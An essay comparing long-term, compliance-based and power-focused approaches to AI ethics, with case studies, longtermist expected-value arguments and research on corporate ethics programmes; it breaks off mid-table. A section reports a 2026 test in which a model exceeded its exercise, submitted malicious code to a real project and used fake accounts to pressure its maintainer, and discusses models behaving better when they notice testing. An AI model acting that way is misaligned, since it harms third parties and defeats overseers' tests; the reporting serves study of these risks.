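# Long-term, compliance-based and power-focused approaches to AI ethics: how they relate and what each offers practice

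## What are the three approaches, and what separates them?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and restrain artificial intelligence, and the practical work of making sure they do. The long-term approach prioritizes preventing catastrophes that would permanently damage humanity's future. "Long-term" refers to how long the damage would last, and such a catastrophe could happen soon. The compliance-based approach means meeting stated requirements, such as checklists, standards, audits and laws, and documenting doing so. The power-focused approach starts with harms that people with little power already suffer, and its central question is who gains and who loses power through an AI system.

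American health systems have used a program to pick out patients who need extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti traces the error to the program's use of health spending as a proxy for health risk. The choice has some logic, since sick people tend to cost more, but it works only for people who can get care, which depends on insurance, steady work, income and where they live. The program still appeared well calibrated across races, meaning roughly that patients with the same score had similar spending whatever their race.

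A compliance officer would want to know which tests the developer had to run, whether anyone ran them, and who signed off the result. As the calibration finding shows, though, the program would have passed a rule that required only calibration. A scholar of power would start with the patients and ask why the health system had spent less on them. A better proxy would correct the scores, but it would give those patients no more say over the insurers, hospitals and vendors that make these decisions. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe would notice that the engineers wanted one thing, measured another, and got a system that optimized the measurement, a pattern that extends well beyond medicine. A hospital can replace a faulty program, but the same gap between what people want and what they specify might be impossible to repair in a system capable enough to resist correction.

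That last reading treats the case as a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that it is a euphemism to call a biased decision about someone's job prospects or credit score a mere "misalignment". The three readers could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about what to call the harm and whom to hold accountable for it.

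| | Long-term | Compliance-based | Power-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Human extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential | Breach of a requirement, and the injury that the requirement exists to prevent | Discrimination, exploitation and loss of control over one's life, often without a single wrongdoer |
| Who suffers it | Everyone alive, and people not yet born | Whomever the rule protects, such as patients or job applicants | Those with least power over the system |
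| Who must act | Developers of the most capable AI, safety researchers, governments | Company staff, auditors, standards bodies, regulators | Affected communities and their allies, lawmakers, and developers who must give up some control |
| Evidence that counts | Theoretical arguments, forecasts, tests of dangerous capabilities | Documents, and measurements against a stated threshold | Testimony, history, studies of who bears the harm |
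| Preferred remedy | Technical control, and limits on the most dangerous systems | Correction to the required standard, on the record, with penalties for breach | Redress and a shift of control, which may mean abandoning the system |

The differences in the evidence row probably cause the most trouble. People who want to prevent a catastrophe cannot wait for one to study, so they must reason from models, analogies and early signs. Critics of power can point to victims and records, and they have reason to distrust a probability that nobody can check. Auditors can examine only what somebody has already decided to measure. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) contrast probabilistic modelling of risk with structural accounts of harm. They suggest that open confrontation between the two communities can, at its best, show which voices and kinds of evidence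 people treat as authoritative.

### Where they came from

The long-term approach was preceded by optimism about advanced AI. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development to stop, declaring around 1998 that reaching "the Singularity" as fast as possible was his "Interim Meaning of Life". The Singularity is a moment when machine intelligence transforms everything, and Yudkowsky expected it to solve humanity's problems. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, in a technical agenda called "Creating Friendly AI", but he never found an answer that satisfied him. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought the worry to a much wider public. Bristow and colleagues trace the underlying problem further back, to mid-twentieth-century work on control theory, but say that many of today's researchers took it up to reduce existential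 risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Part of the motive was longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

The compliance-based approach comes from older work in research ethics. Ratti points to the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects after years of discussion in the United States. Its principles were deliberately general, so that people who disagreed about particular experiments could still accept them. From about 2016, governments, expert groups and companies wrote principles for AI in the same spirit. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) found that public bodies, experts and private firms ranked these principles differently, and that their priorities influenced the debate's overall outcome.

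A company cannot comply with a principle such as fairness until someone chooses a measure and a threshold, sets a date, and makes a named person responsible. The compliance-based approach proper begins with these decisions, and it takes the form of law when a legislature makes them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits systems whose purposes carry what the Act classes as unacceptable risk.

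Power-focused work grew out of critical theory and science and technology studies, the academic study of how societies and technologies shape one another, and also draws on research on race, gender and labour. Its subjects include facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent and the abuse of crowdworkers. *Design Justice* (2020), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, is a landmark for the practice of putting affected communities at the centre of design. Writers in this tradition differ in how much change they want. Rosalie Waelen, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, holds that the familiar AI principles already share a concern with emancipation and empowerment, so AI ethics is a critical theory whether or not its practitioners call it one. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, wants more change. He argues that AI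 runs on the shared habits of everyone who uses digital media, so an ethics addressed to individuals making moral choices is misdirected.

### Why "safety against ethics" is a poor map

Public debate is usually divided into only two sides, AI safety and AI ethics, which are research communities rather than approaches. The safety community focuses on alignment, robustness and catastrophic risk, and the ethics community on fairness, accountability and social harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both as distinct fields to the mid-2010s. The ethics community has had two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018, while safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference exclusively their own and share much of their latest work as preprints and blog posts.

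The split became famous in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who also wanted to reduce AI's harm to society attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. In a paper first posted that December, Bristow and colleagues describe the caricature that grew out of this exchange, in which technically minded believers in AI's power feared extinction while social critics thought the power was hype.

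The main factual disagreement between safety and ethics researchers is over how likely developers are to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, whereas ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. These estimates shape their views on how urgent the work is, what regulation would be proportionate, and even whether the other side is arguing in good faith. But agreeing on the probability would not end the dispute, because people with different values could still divide a budget differently. Bristow and colleagues associate the safety agenda with broadly utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. They associate the ethics agenda with egalitarian or prioritarian values, which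 give special weight to those who carry most of society's burdens.

The two-sided picture leaves out compliance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both communities write about governance, but with different aims. Ethics researchers want to assign liability and keep developers accountable, while safety researchers want systems that stay robust and reliable for as long as they are in use. Their tools reflect these aims. Ethics researchers have contributed bias audits and "model cards", which document a model's properties and intended uses. Safety researchers have contributed risk-assessment frameworks and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A company's compliance officer may use tools from both communities without belonging to either.

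Both communities are also divided internally. Much safety research deals with noisy data, software faults and attacks by hackers, and requires no view about the far future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism, or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. On the ethics side, *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* sorts the literature into work grounded in Western philosophy, work in mathematics and statistics, and work from critical studies of data and algorithms. A statistician who derives a fairness measure and a sociologist who studies exploitation may attend the same conference and disagree about what is wrong. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that writers sometimes treat alignment as a third camp and sometimes place it under safety or ethics.

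The terms used for these approaches are also misleading. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality are hardly "short-term" problems, since they will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is doubtful because loss of control over AI may do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that a biased policing tool does not endanger the people it misidentifies. Some ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the survival of a particular community.

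Some observers described more than two sides to the debate early on. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, set business and national-security motives beside the fear of future catastrophe and the alarm over present problems. By September 2026, this broader view was common in journalism. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but one among a range of voices and ideologies. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues wrote that mainstream party politics had not entirely taken over the divide. Two years later, the picture at the head of McQue's guide included David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon, alongside the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li,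 the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

### Two recent classifications

Scholars have also tried to sort AI ethics by how people do it. Groen, Sharon and Becker (2026), in *An overview of AI ethics*, reviewed the literature and found three lenses through which authors formulate moral concerns. Authors who work from principles treat concerns as universal, stable and applicable across settings, and often fix them in advance. Those who study lived realities observe how people and AI systems interact in particular places, usually on a small scale. The third lens, power structures, covers the cultural, political and economic conditions under which companies develop AI. Groen and colleagues argue that most earlier overviews covered only principles and so made the field seem less rich than it is.

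Their lens of power structures closely matches the power-focused approach, and their separate lens for lived realities usefully corrects it. A nurse's daily struggle with a badly designed alert is a moral matter even if no theory of domination explains it. Principles are only the starting point for compliance, and the scheme has no separate place for the forms, audits and penalties that turn them into obligations. It also has no separate lens for catastrophe. One could include catastrophe under a principle of safety, or as a question about who controls a dangerous technology, but either way the scheme would miss the permanence of the loss, which matters most to the long-term approach.

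Ratti distinguishes three approaches by how each relates ethics to AI. "Ethics and AI" compares a system's tasks, and the goals they serve, with moral commitments that exist independently of it. For example, an ethicist can judge whether a program that screens mortgage applications excludes people on unlawful or unjust grounds without examining how the program works inside. "Ethics in AI" does examine the system's workings, and tries to build the right commitments into the training data, the training process and the resulting model. Ratti's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, defended it as calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and White defendants. The news organisation ProPublica judged it by predictive equality, which requires that people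 who do not reoffend be equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their race. Each side could be right by its own measure, and the choice between the measures is a moral one. "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the shared practices around it, such as medicine or teaching, change each other. The health program belongs here because no one could have found the harm from its code or purpose alone, without knowing who could get to a doctor.

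This scheme helps an institution identify the people it needs. Comparing systems with outside commitments takes lawyers and philosophers; building the commitments in takes engineers who can also get things done inside a company; studying the effects on a practice takes social scientists and philosophers of technology. The scheme is much less helpful for disputes about priorities, because it sorts kinds of work and those disputes concern kinds of harm. Ratti puts Waelen's theory of power under "ethics and AI", the same heading as the AI Act. The long-term approach is split, with safety as a principle under "ethics and AI" and the technical work on alignment under "ethics in AI".

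Ratti's paper may be most useful for identifying a common mistake, which is to fault one kind of AI ethics for not pursuing the goals of another. In a 2023 article, Luke Munn called AI principles meaningless, toothless and too abstract to apply. Ratti replies that Munn expects principles to work as rules. A rule settles a question and ends the reasoning, whereas people weigh principles against each other, much as they do the general provisions of a constitution, and leave the detailed standards to particular communities. Munn's criticism would be fair to an equally vague engineering proposal, but it is not fair to a statement of principles.

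The reply is persuasive about vagueness but less so about enforcement. Munn also complained that nothing happens to those who ignore the principles, and a community won't turn them into standards if that community is a company that doesn't want to. Still, the diagnosis also applies to the three approaches. An auditor who checks a hiring tool has not failed merely because employers still hold more power than applicants, and research on controlling future systems is not wrong merely because it doesn't address current wage disputes. The objection becomes fair when someone presents one approach as sufficient for ethical practice, because whatever that approach omits then goes undone.

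In practice few people need to make that claim, since the approaches are emphases and one person can hold several. Resseguier, in *Power and inequalities*, argues that AI ethics neglects structures of power, and in the same chapter calls for institutional processes with mechanisms to ensure compliance. In the publisher's description, Mühlhoff's book *The Ethics of AI* focuses on exploitation rather than doomsday scenarios, yet better regulation is among the remedies listed. Alex London and Hoda Heidari, whose 2024 paper Ratti discusses, work on alignment but complain that the field draws its values too much from the rich countries where developers live. They respond with a formal model of what people are actually able to do and be. It would be hard, and not very important, to place them on one side of a divide between safety and ethics.

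### Five tests of a basis for practice

Five questions help to judge whether an approach can guide people who build, buy or regulate AI. That is a separate matter from whether its moral starting point is true.

1. Can a practitioner tell from it what to do? A developer with a release date needs something definite enough to settle the decision. General principles may pass this test with help, if somebody has the job of turning them into standards.

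2. Which harms can the people who use it see? A calibration check could not expose what was wrong with the health program. Records of past injury have the opposite limitation, in that they contain nothing about an injury that has yet to happen.

3. Does it bind when obeying is costly? Ratti quotes the historians of data Chris Wiggins and Matthew Jones, who find it unclear how anyone persuades colleagues to accept ethical constraints, particularly ones that "would reduce profit". He also cites the firing of Timnit Gebru from Google's Ethical AI team, which Google described as a resignation.

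4. Can outsiders check it? ProPublica could dispute Northpointe's account of COMPAS because its reporters obtained scores and court records and did their own analysis. If only the developer holds the evidence, everyone else has to take its conclusions on trust.

5. Can its users discover and correct its mistakes? Yudkowsky reversed his view of the Singularity by thinking about it further, but an institution cannot count on that. It needs some route by which bad news reaches the people who set its priorities, and they need the authority to change course.

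The third and fifth tests are in tension. If managers cannot waive a rule under commercial pressure, they also cannot quickly fix it when it turns out to measure the wrong thing, and making the rule easier to revise also makes it easier to weaken.

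## Why put long-term risk first?

The case for putting long-term risk first has four premises: future people matter as much as people alive now, there could be very many of them, advanced AI could prevent them from existing or leave them permanently worse off, and people today can reduce that risk. If all four are true, even a small reduction in the risk may do more good than almost any other use of the same money.

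The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its best-known illustration in 1984. A war that killed 99 percent of humanity would be a tragedy, and recovery would take centuries. Parfit held that killing everyone would be many times worse, although the death toll would be only slightly higher, because there would be no future generations. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) turns this into a rule for action called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future that avoids existential catastrophe.

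### The arithmetic

Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives it saves is the number of lives at stake multiplied by that change in probability. If we count only the about 8 billion people alive today, that is 8,000 lives. If we also count 100 trillion future people, it is about 100 million.

The figure of 10¹⁴ comes from *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021). They reach it by assuming that humanity lasts about a million years, as a mammal species might, with ten billion people in each century. They consider this far too low because it leaves out the settlement of space and the possibility of conscious digital minds. Since the largest scenarios dominate any average, they think a reasonable estimate must be at least 10²⁴. But they sympathise with readers who don't want the whole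 case to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they also do the calculations with smaller numbers.

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the thesis that effects on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away, are the most important feature of what people do today. They test it by asking what $100 can buy. Bednets that protect against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, and they treat this as about the best that near-term spending can do.

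| Expected lives saved per $100 | If 10¹⁴ future people | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first column, asteroid detection does much worse than bednets, pandemic preparedness does slightly worse, and only AI safety does better. Anyone who distrusts the larger population estimates must therefore rely on the case for AI safety, whose figures are the least well supported of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would reduce the probability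 of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of this work.

They have two kinds of catastrophe in mind. In a takeover, an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It gathers resources and removes threats to its own survival, because both are useful for almost any goal, and eventually eliminates or suppresses people. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian government gets such a system first and uses it to make its rule permanent. (Other writers describe a gradual loss of control, which is hard to separate from present imbalances of power.) Both catastrophes would have lasting effects, whereas most effects of an action fade or cancel out over the centuries. Extinction is permanent, and a machine could enforce a regime for as long as civilisation lasts.

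### Why high risk can weaken the case

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that making a century safer is not necessarily more valuable when the century is more dangerous, though it seems obvious that it must be. He uses a simple model from Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

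v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, and the two add up to v/r. So the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival at that level of risk is worth only five centuries on average. Halving a risk of 2% adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries on average. In both cases the gain is half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk gains one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

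In this model, the figure of 100 million lives also depends on a very low risk. With ten billion people a century and a constant risk, an expected 10¹⁴ future people requires a risk of about 0.01% per century. If the risk is 20% per century, the same one-in-a-million cut saves about 50,000 expected lives, which is only about six times the 8,000 saved among people now alive.

Thorstad tries several ways to justify the larger number. If each century is more valuable than the last by the same amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth four and a half centuries. If an action today could instead lower the risk in every future century by a tenth, which would be an extraordinary achievement, the gain at 20% risk would still be only five-ninths of a century.

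The case for putting long-term risk first can succeed if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which its technology had outrun its wisdom. If this period lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and a much safer one follows, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains roughly fr(1 − r)^(N−1) multiplied by the value of the safe future. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, with 0.1% afterwards, the gain is only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, with someone who faces the same odds every day for a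 year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

So the argument works only if the risk falls soon and by a very large factor. It might fall if humanity grows wiser and more united, but Thorstad replies that some countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would raise their stake in human survival at most twentyfold, which is much too little. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety and the risk falls towards zero. But the danger in that model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction fear new technology, and Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at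 only one in ten thousand over the next century, and a hostile superintelligence could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad sets aside, as too large for a single paper, the reason for expecting the risk to fall that matters most here: advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by enabling one authority to manage every other risk. Many people who worry about AI do think of it as a danger that humanity has to survive only once. This would restore the astronomical numbers, but it is a conjecture about how the technology will turn out, and some versions of it closely resemble the permanent regime that Greaves and MacAskill count as a catastrophe. Thorstad's objection means that anyone who multiplies a high estimate of the risk by a huge future population needs to explain why the risk will fall. It does not show that reducing existential risk is unimportant.

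### Objections to the premises

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly for the uncontroversial reason that future benefits may never arrive. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. An endless future with ten billion people a century then adds up to only about ten billion lives, and the one-in-a-million cut is worth 10,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate defeats their argument, but they reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such a rate. It is hard to see why a person's date of birth should affect how much their suffering matters. Economists are less united. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a rate of zero. Sceptics can also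 use Thorstad's model, in which a high and lasting risk of extinction shrinks the expected future without any preference for the present.

Others doubt that it is bad for possible people never to exist. According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody suffers from not having been born. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the missing generations would add nothing to the loss. Greaves and MacAskill respond by considering instead AI catastrophes that leave a large population, which could include conscious machines. People of some kind will exist either way, so what matters is how well they will live. This reply answers most person-affecting views, but the argument then depends on the less familiar claim that AI could determine the quality of life for ages to come, rather than on the familiar fear that AI will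 kill everyone.

Tiny probabilities pose another problem. Imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles "fanatical". Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding fanaticism also causes problems. Consider a series of bets in which each has a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before, and a far larger prize. A theory that rules out the last bet must at some point rule out accepting a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, however large that prize is. This leads to very odd choices in other cases.

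Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities in their own case are not so extreme. They note that people wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and they estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has ten times that probability of averting catastrophe. This is a good reply for a government but a weaker one for a private donor, since a $10,000 gift would, in proportion, change the odds by one in ten billion.

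The objection from ignorance seems to me the most serious, though not in every form.

 

Everyday choices have unpredictable effects for centuries, if only by changing who meets whom, but these effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. The possibility that people today lack the relevant ideas is harder to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have known to promote science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. Safety work can also backfire. Thorstad notes that leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards Earth.

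Greaves and MacAskill reply that the argument needs only expected values, and that uncertainty is a reason to fund research into which measures work, or to save money until somebody knows. They also describe what a sceptic would have to believe. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion reduces that chance by only 0.001% of itself, then $100 spent on reducing the risk saves 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, and admit that the point is contentious. The challenge to the sceptic is fair, but it relies on their judgement of what is reasonable rather than on the kind of evidence that supports bednets. To their credit, they name the cost-effectiveness numbers, ignorance of distant effects and fanaticism as the weakest points in their case.

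Even if an option would be best for the far future, people may have no duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue for such a duty on the principle that when the stakes are very high, and acting requires no serious wrong and only modest sacrifice, people ought to do roughly what is best. Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting such a principle. Karri Heikkinen draws an objection from moral views on which small benefits to many people can't be added up to outweigh a large loss to one. On such a view, a slightly better chance for each of a trillion strangers might never outweigh a child's death from malaria. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people feel obliged to vote or to cut their carbon emissions, though the benefit to any one person is tiny. But they concede in a note that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to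 save many identified people. They also deny that their view would excuse atrocities committed for the sake of the future.

### The case that needs no longtermism

A catastrophe within the next few years would kill people who are alive now, which is terrible on almost any moral view and at any discount rate. On the cautious AI figures, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in 100,000. Counting only people alive now, that saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. A donor who wants to save the most lives should still prefer bednets, at $4,000 a life, but rich countries routinely spend far more than $12,500 to prevent one death on the roads. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $250 a life, and AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets even without counting future people.

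These sums assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, that it happens while today's population is still alive, and that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in a hundred. Thorstad grants that some measures against existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people now living, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. His objection does little to weaken this argument, because danger in later centuries doesn't change how many people are alive now.

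Timing matters much more if the argument counts only people now alive. Most of them will have died of other causes by 2095, so a catastrophe then would be much less bad than one in 2035. If all future generations count, the two are almost equally bad.

The best-known estimates give little information about timing, and they differ widely. In a survey published in 2018, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, 352 leading AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave the same median for AI, and 19% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Ord's one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe this century, while the astronomer Martin Rees's 50%, from 2003, is for the collapse of civilisation, from which people might recover. The spread therefore comes partly from differences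 in what was estimated and partly from who gave the estimates. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are likely to be more worried than most, although this explanation fits the survey of AI researchers less well.

Two people could also agree on a figure for 2100 while one expected the danger in five years and the other in fifty. All these figures predate the AI systems now in use. Many ethics researchers doubt that uncontrollable agents are coming at all, and how the systems of 2026 behave is relevant to that doubt.

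### What a test in 2026 revealed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

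To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. More worryingly, it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. Anthropic also replayed the attack from its middle or later stages. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of these replays. In a separate test, where researchers added evidence that the targets were real, it reports that the model stopped in only 5%.

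This is good evidence for part of the third premise. A capable system pursued its assigned goal by unauthorised means, and being able to recognise the harm did not reliably stop it. Unlike the health program, which could only produce scores, this system could itself take actions that affected strangers. AISI's definition of alignment includes respecting the limits a model has been given, which this system clearly failed to do.

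The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. The model was trying to finish an exercise, one maintainer's refusal was enough to block it, and the run eventually timed out. Tech Times UK also reports AISI's caution that the faulty reasoning may not have caused the attack and may only have justified what the model was already doing. If so, reading the model's written reasoning will not show an overseer what drives its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

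Newer models behaved better, but the two investigations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as whether training has improved or the models have become better at noticing when they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, test results could keep improving while behavior in ordinary use did not, so better results would not be reliable evidence that the risk was falling.

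### How far the approach guides practice

The long-term approach leads to fairly definite advice for companies that build the most capable models. They should test for dangerous abilities before release, isolate the tests from the outside world, and hold back any system they cannot control. Developers try to turn this advice into commitments through frontier safety frameworks, their published rules on dangerous capabilities.

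Putting long-term risk first offers almost no help to a hospital choosing software to rank patients. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Greaves and MacAskill's version is mainly about which career to choose and how to spend money that could go to any cause. Maxipok would not help the hospital decide between two vendors, because neither choice noticeably changes the odds of human survival. It would also give no weight to the injury to the Black patients whom the health program underrated, unless that injury affected those odds. People using this approach can identify a harm that has no victims yet, which no audit of past decisions could find, but they can overlook a serious harm from which humanity as a whole will recover. Critics also say the approach distracts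 attention from such harms, which is a claim about where people and money go in practice.

When restraint conflicts with a developer's interests, longtermism gives the developer an enormous reason to hold back but no penalty for failing to. It can even give the developer an excuse, since managers who believe their laboratory is the most careful can conclude that humanity is safer if they keep building. Outsiders have no way to check the 0.1% that goes into an expected-value argument, even though they can check the multiplication. They can also check conduct, as AISI did in July, and its findings appeared on the same day as Anthropic's own.

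Correcting mistakes is harder still, because nobody can learn from an extinction after it happens. People have to learn from near misses instead. AISI's *Incident Report* records that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, which led the institute to discover what the agents had done. It has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Such feedback can fix a testing procedure within weeks, but it does almost nothing to settle whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

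## What can checklists and compliance achieve?

The compliance-based approach has a long record, because companies were running ethics programmes decades before they had AI. In *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, a 1994 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, the business scholar Lynn Sharp Paine distinguished two kinds of programme. A compliance programme tries to prevent lawbreaking through rules, monitoring and punishment, and lawyers usually run it. An integrity programme tries to get employees to govern themselves by shared values, and makes managers throughout the company responsible for it. Paine wanted companies to keep the rules, but she argued that people who aim only to stay within the law have little reason to do better than it requires.

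In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999), Gary Weaver and Linda Treviño tested this distinction by surveying employees of a large financial services company. Employees who thought the company's ethics programme was about values did better on seven outcomes. Weaver (2014) recalls in *Encouraging ethics in organizations* that they saw less misconduct, for instance, asked for ethical advice more often and felt freer to bring managers bad news. A perceived emphasis on compliance was linked to better results on only four of these outcomes. Willingness to report misconduct was linked to the combination of the two emphases, presumably because people report a colleague when they both care about the rule and expect someone to act.

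These findings rest on the perceptions of one company's employees, and people who already trust their managers may think well of any programme. But a larger survey by Treviño and others had similar results. Killingsworth (2012), in *Modeling the Message*, reports that values-based programmes in that survey did better on every goal, and that a company's culture mattered even more than its type of programme. Fair treatment of staff and visible commitment from senior managers were associated with less misconduct and more reporting of it. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that later collapsed over the Enron scandal, surveyed more than 2,800 employees of six large American companies. According to Workforce's *Are you thinking of instituting an ethics/compliance program?*, it found that a programme that employees believe exists to protect top managers can lead to more unethical conduct than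 no programme at all.

Legislators can do only so much about this. *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), by Weaver, Treviño and Philip Cochran, found that outside pressures more strongly influenced how much a programme covered, while management's commitment more strongly influenced whether it relied on compliance or values. So a law can make a company set up a programme, but the company can still choose a cheap one. Weaver and Treviño's survey of corporate practice found that the vast majority of firms had committed to the less costly and possibly more symbolic side of ethics. Written codes seem to have some value. Among 613 American management accountants in *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, those whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing, but they were no more inclined to report what they did see.

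### From a principle to a signature

To make a principle something staff can comply with, an organisation turns it into a requirement, writes a question to check that requirement, collects evidence for the answer and has someone sign it off. Operating theatres and personnel departments both do this, but much more of the principle's meaning can be lost in a personnel department.

| Step | Preventing infection in surgery | Treating job applicants fairly | What the hiring version can lose |
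|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Give antibiotics in the hour before the incision | Measure every year whether the software selects some groups less often | Every kind of unfairness that the requirement does not mention |
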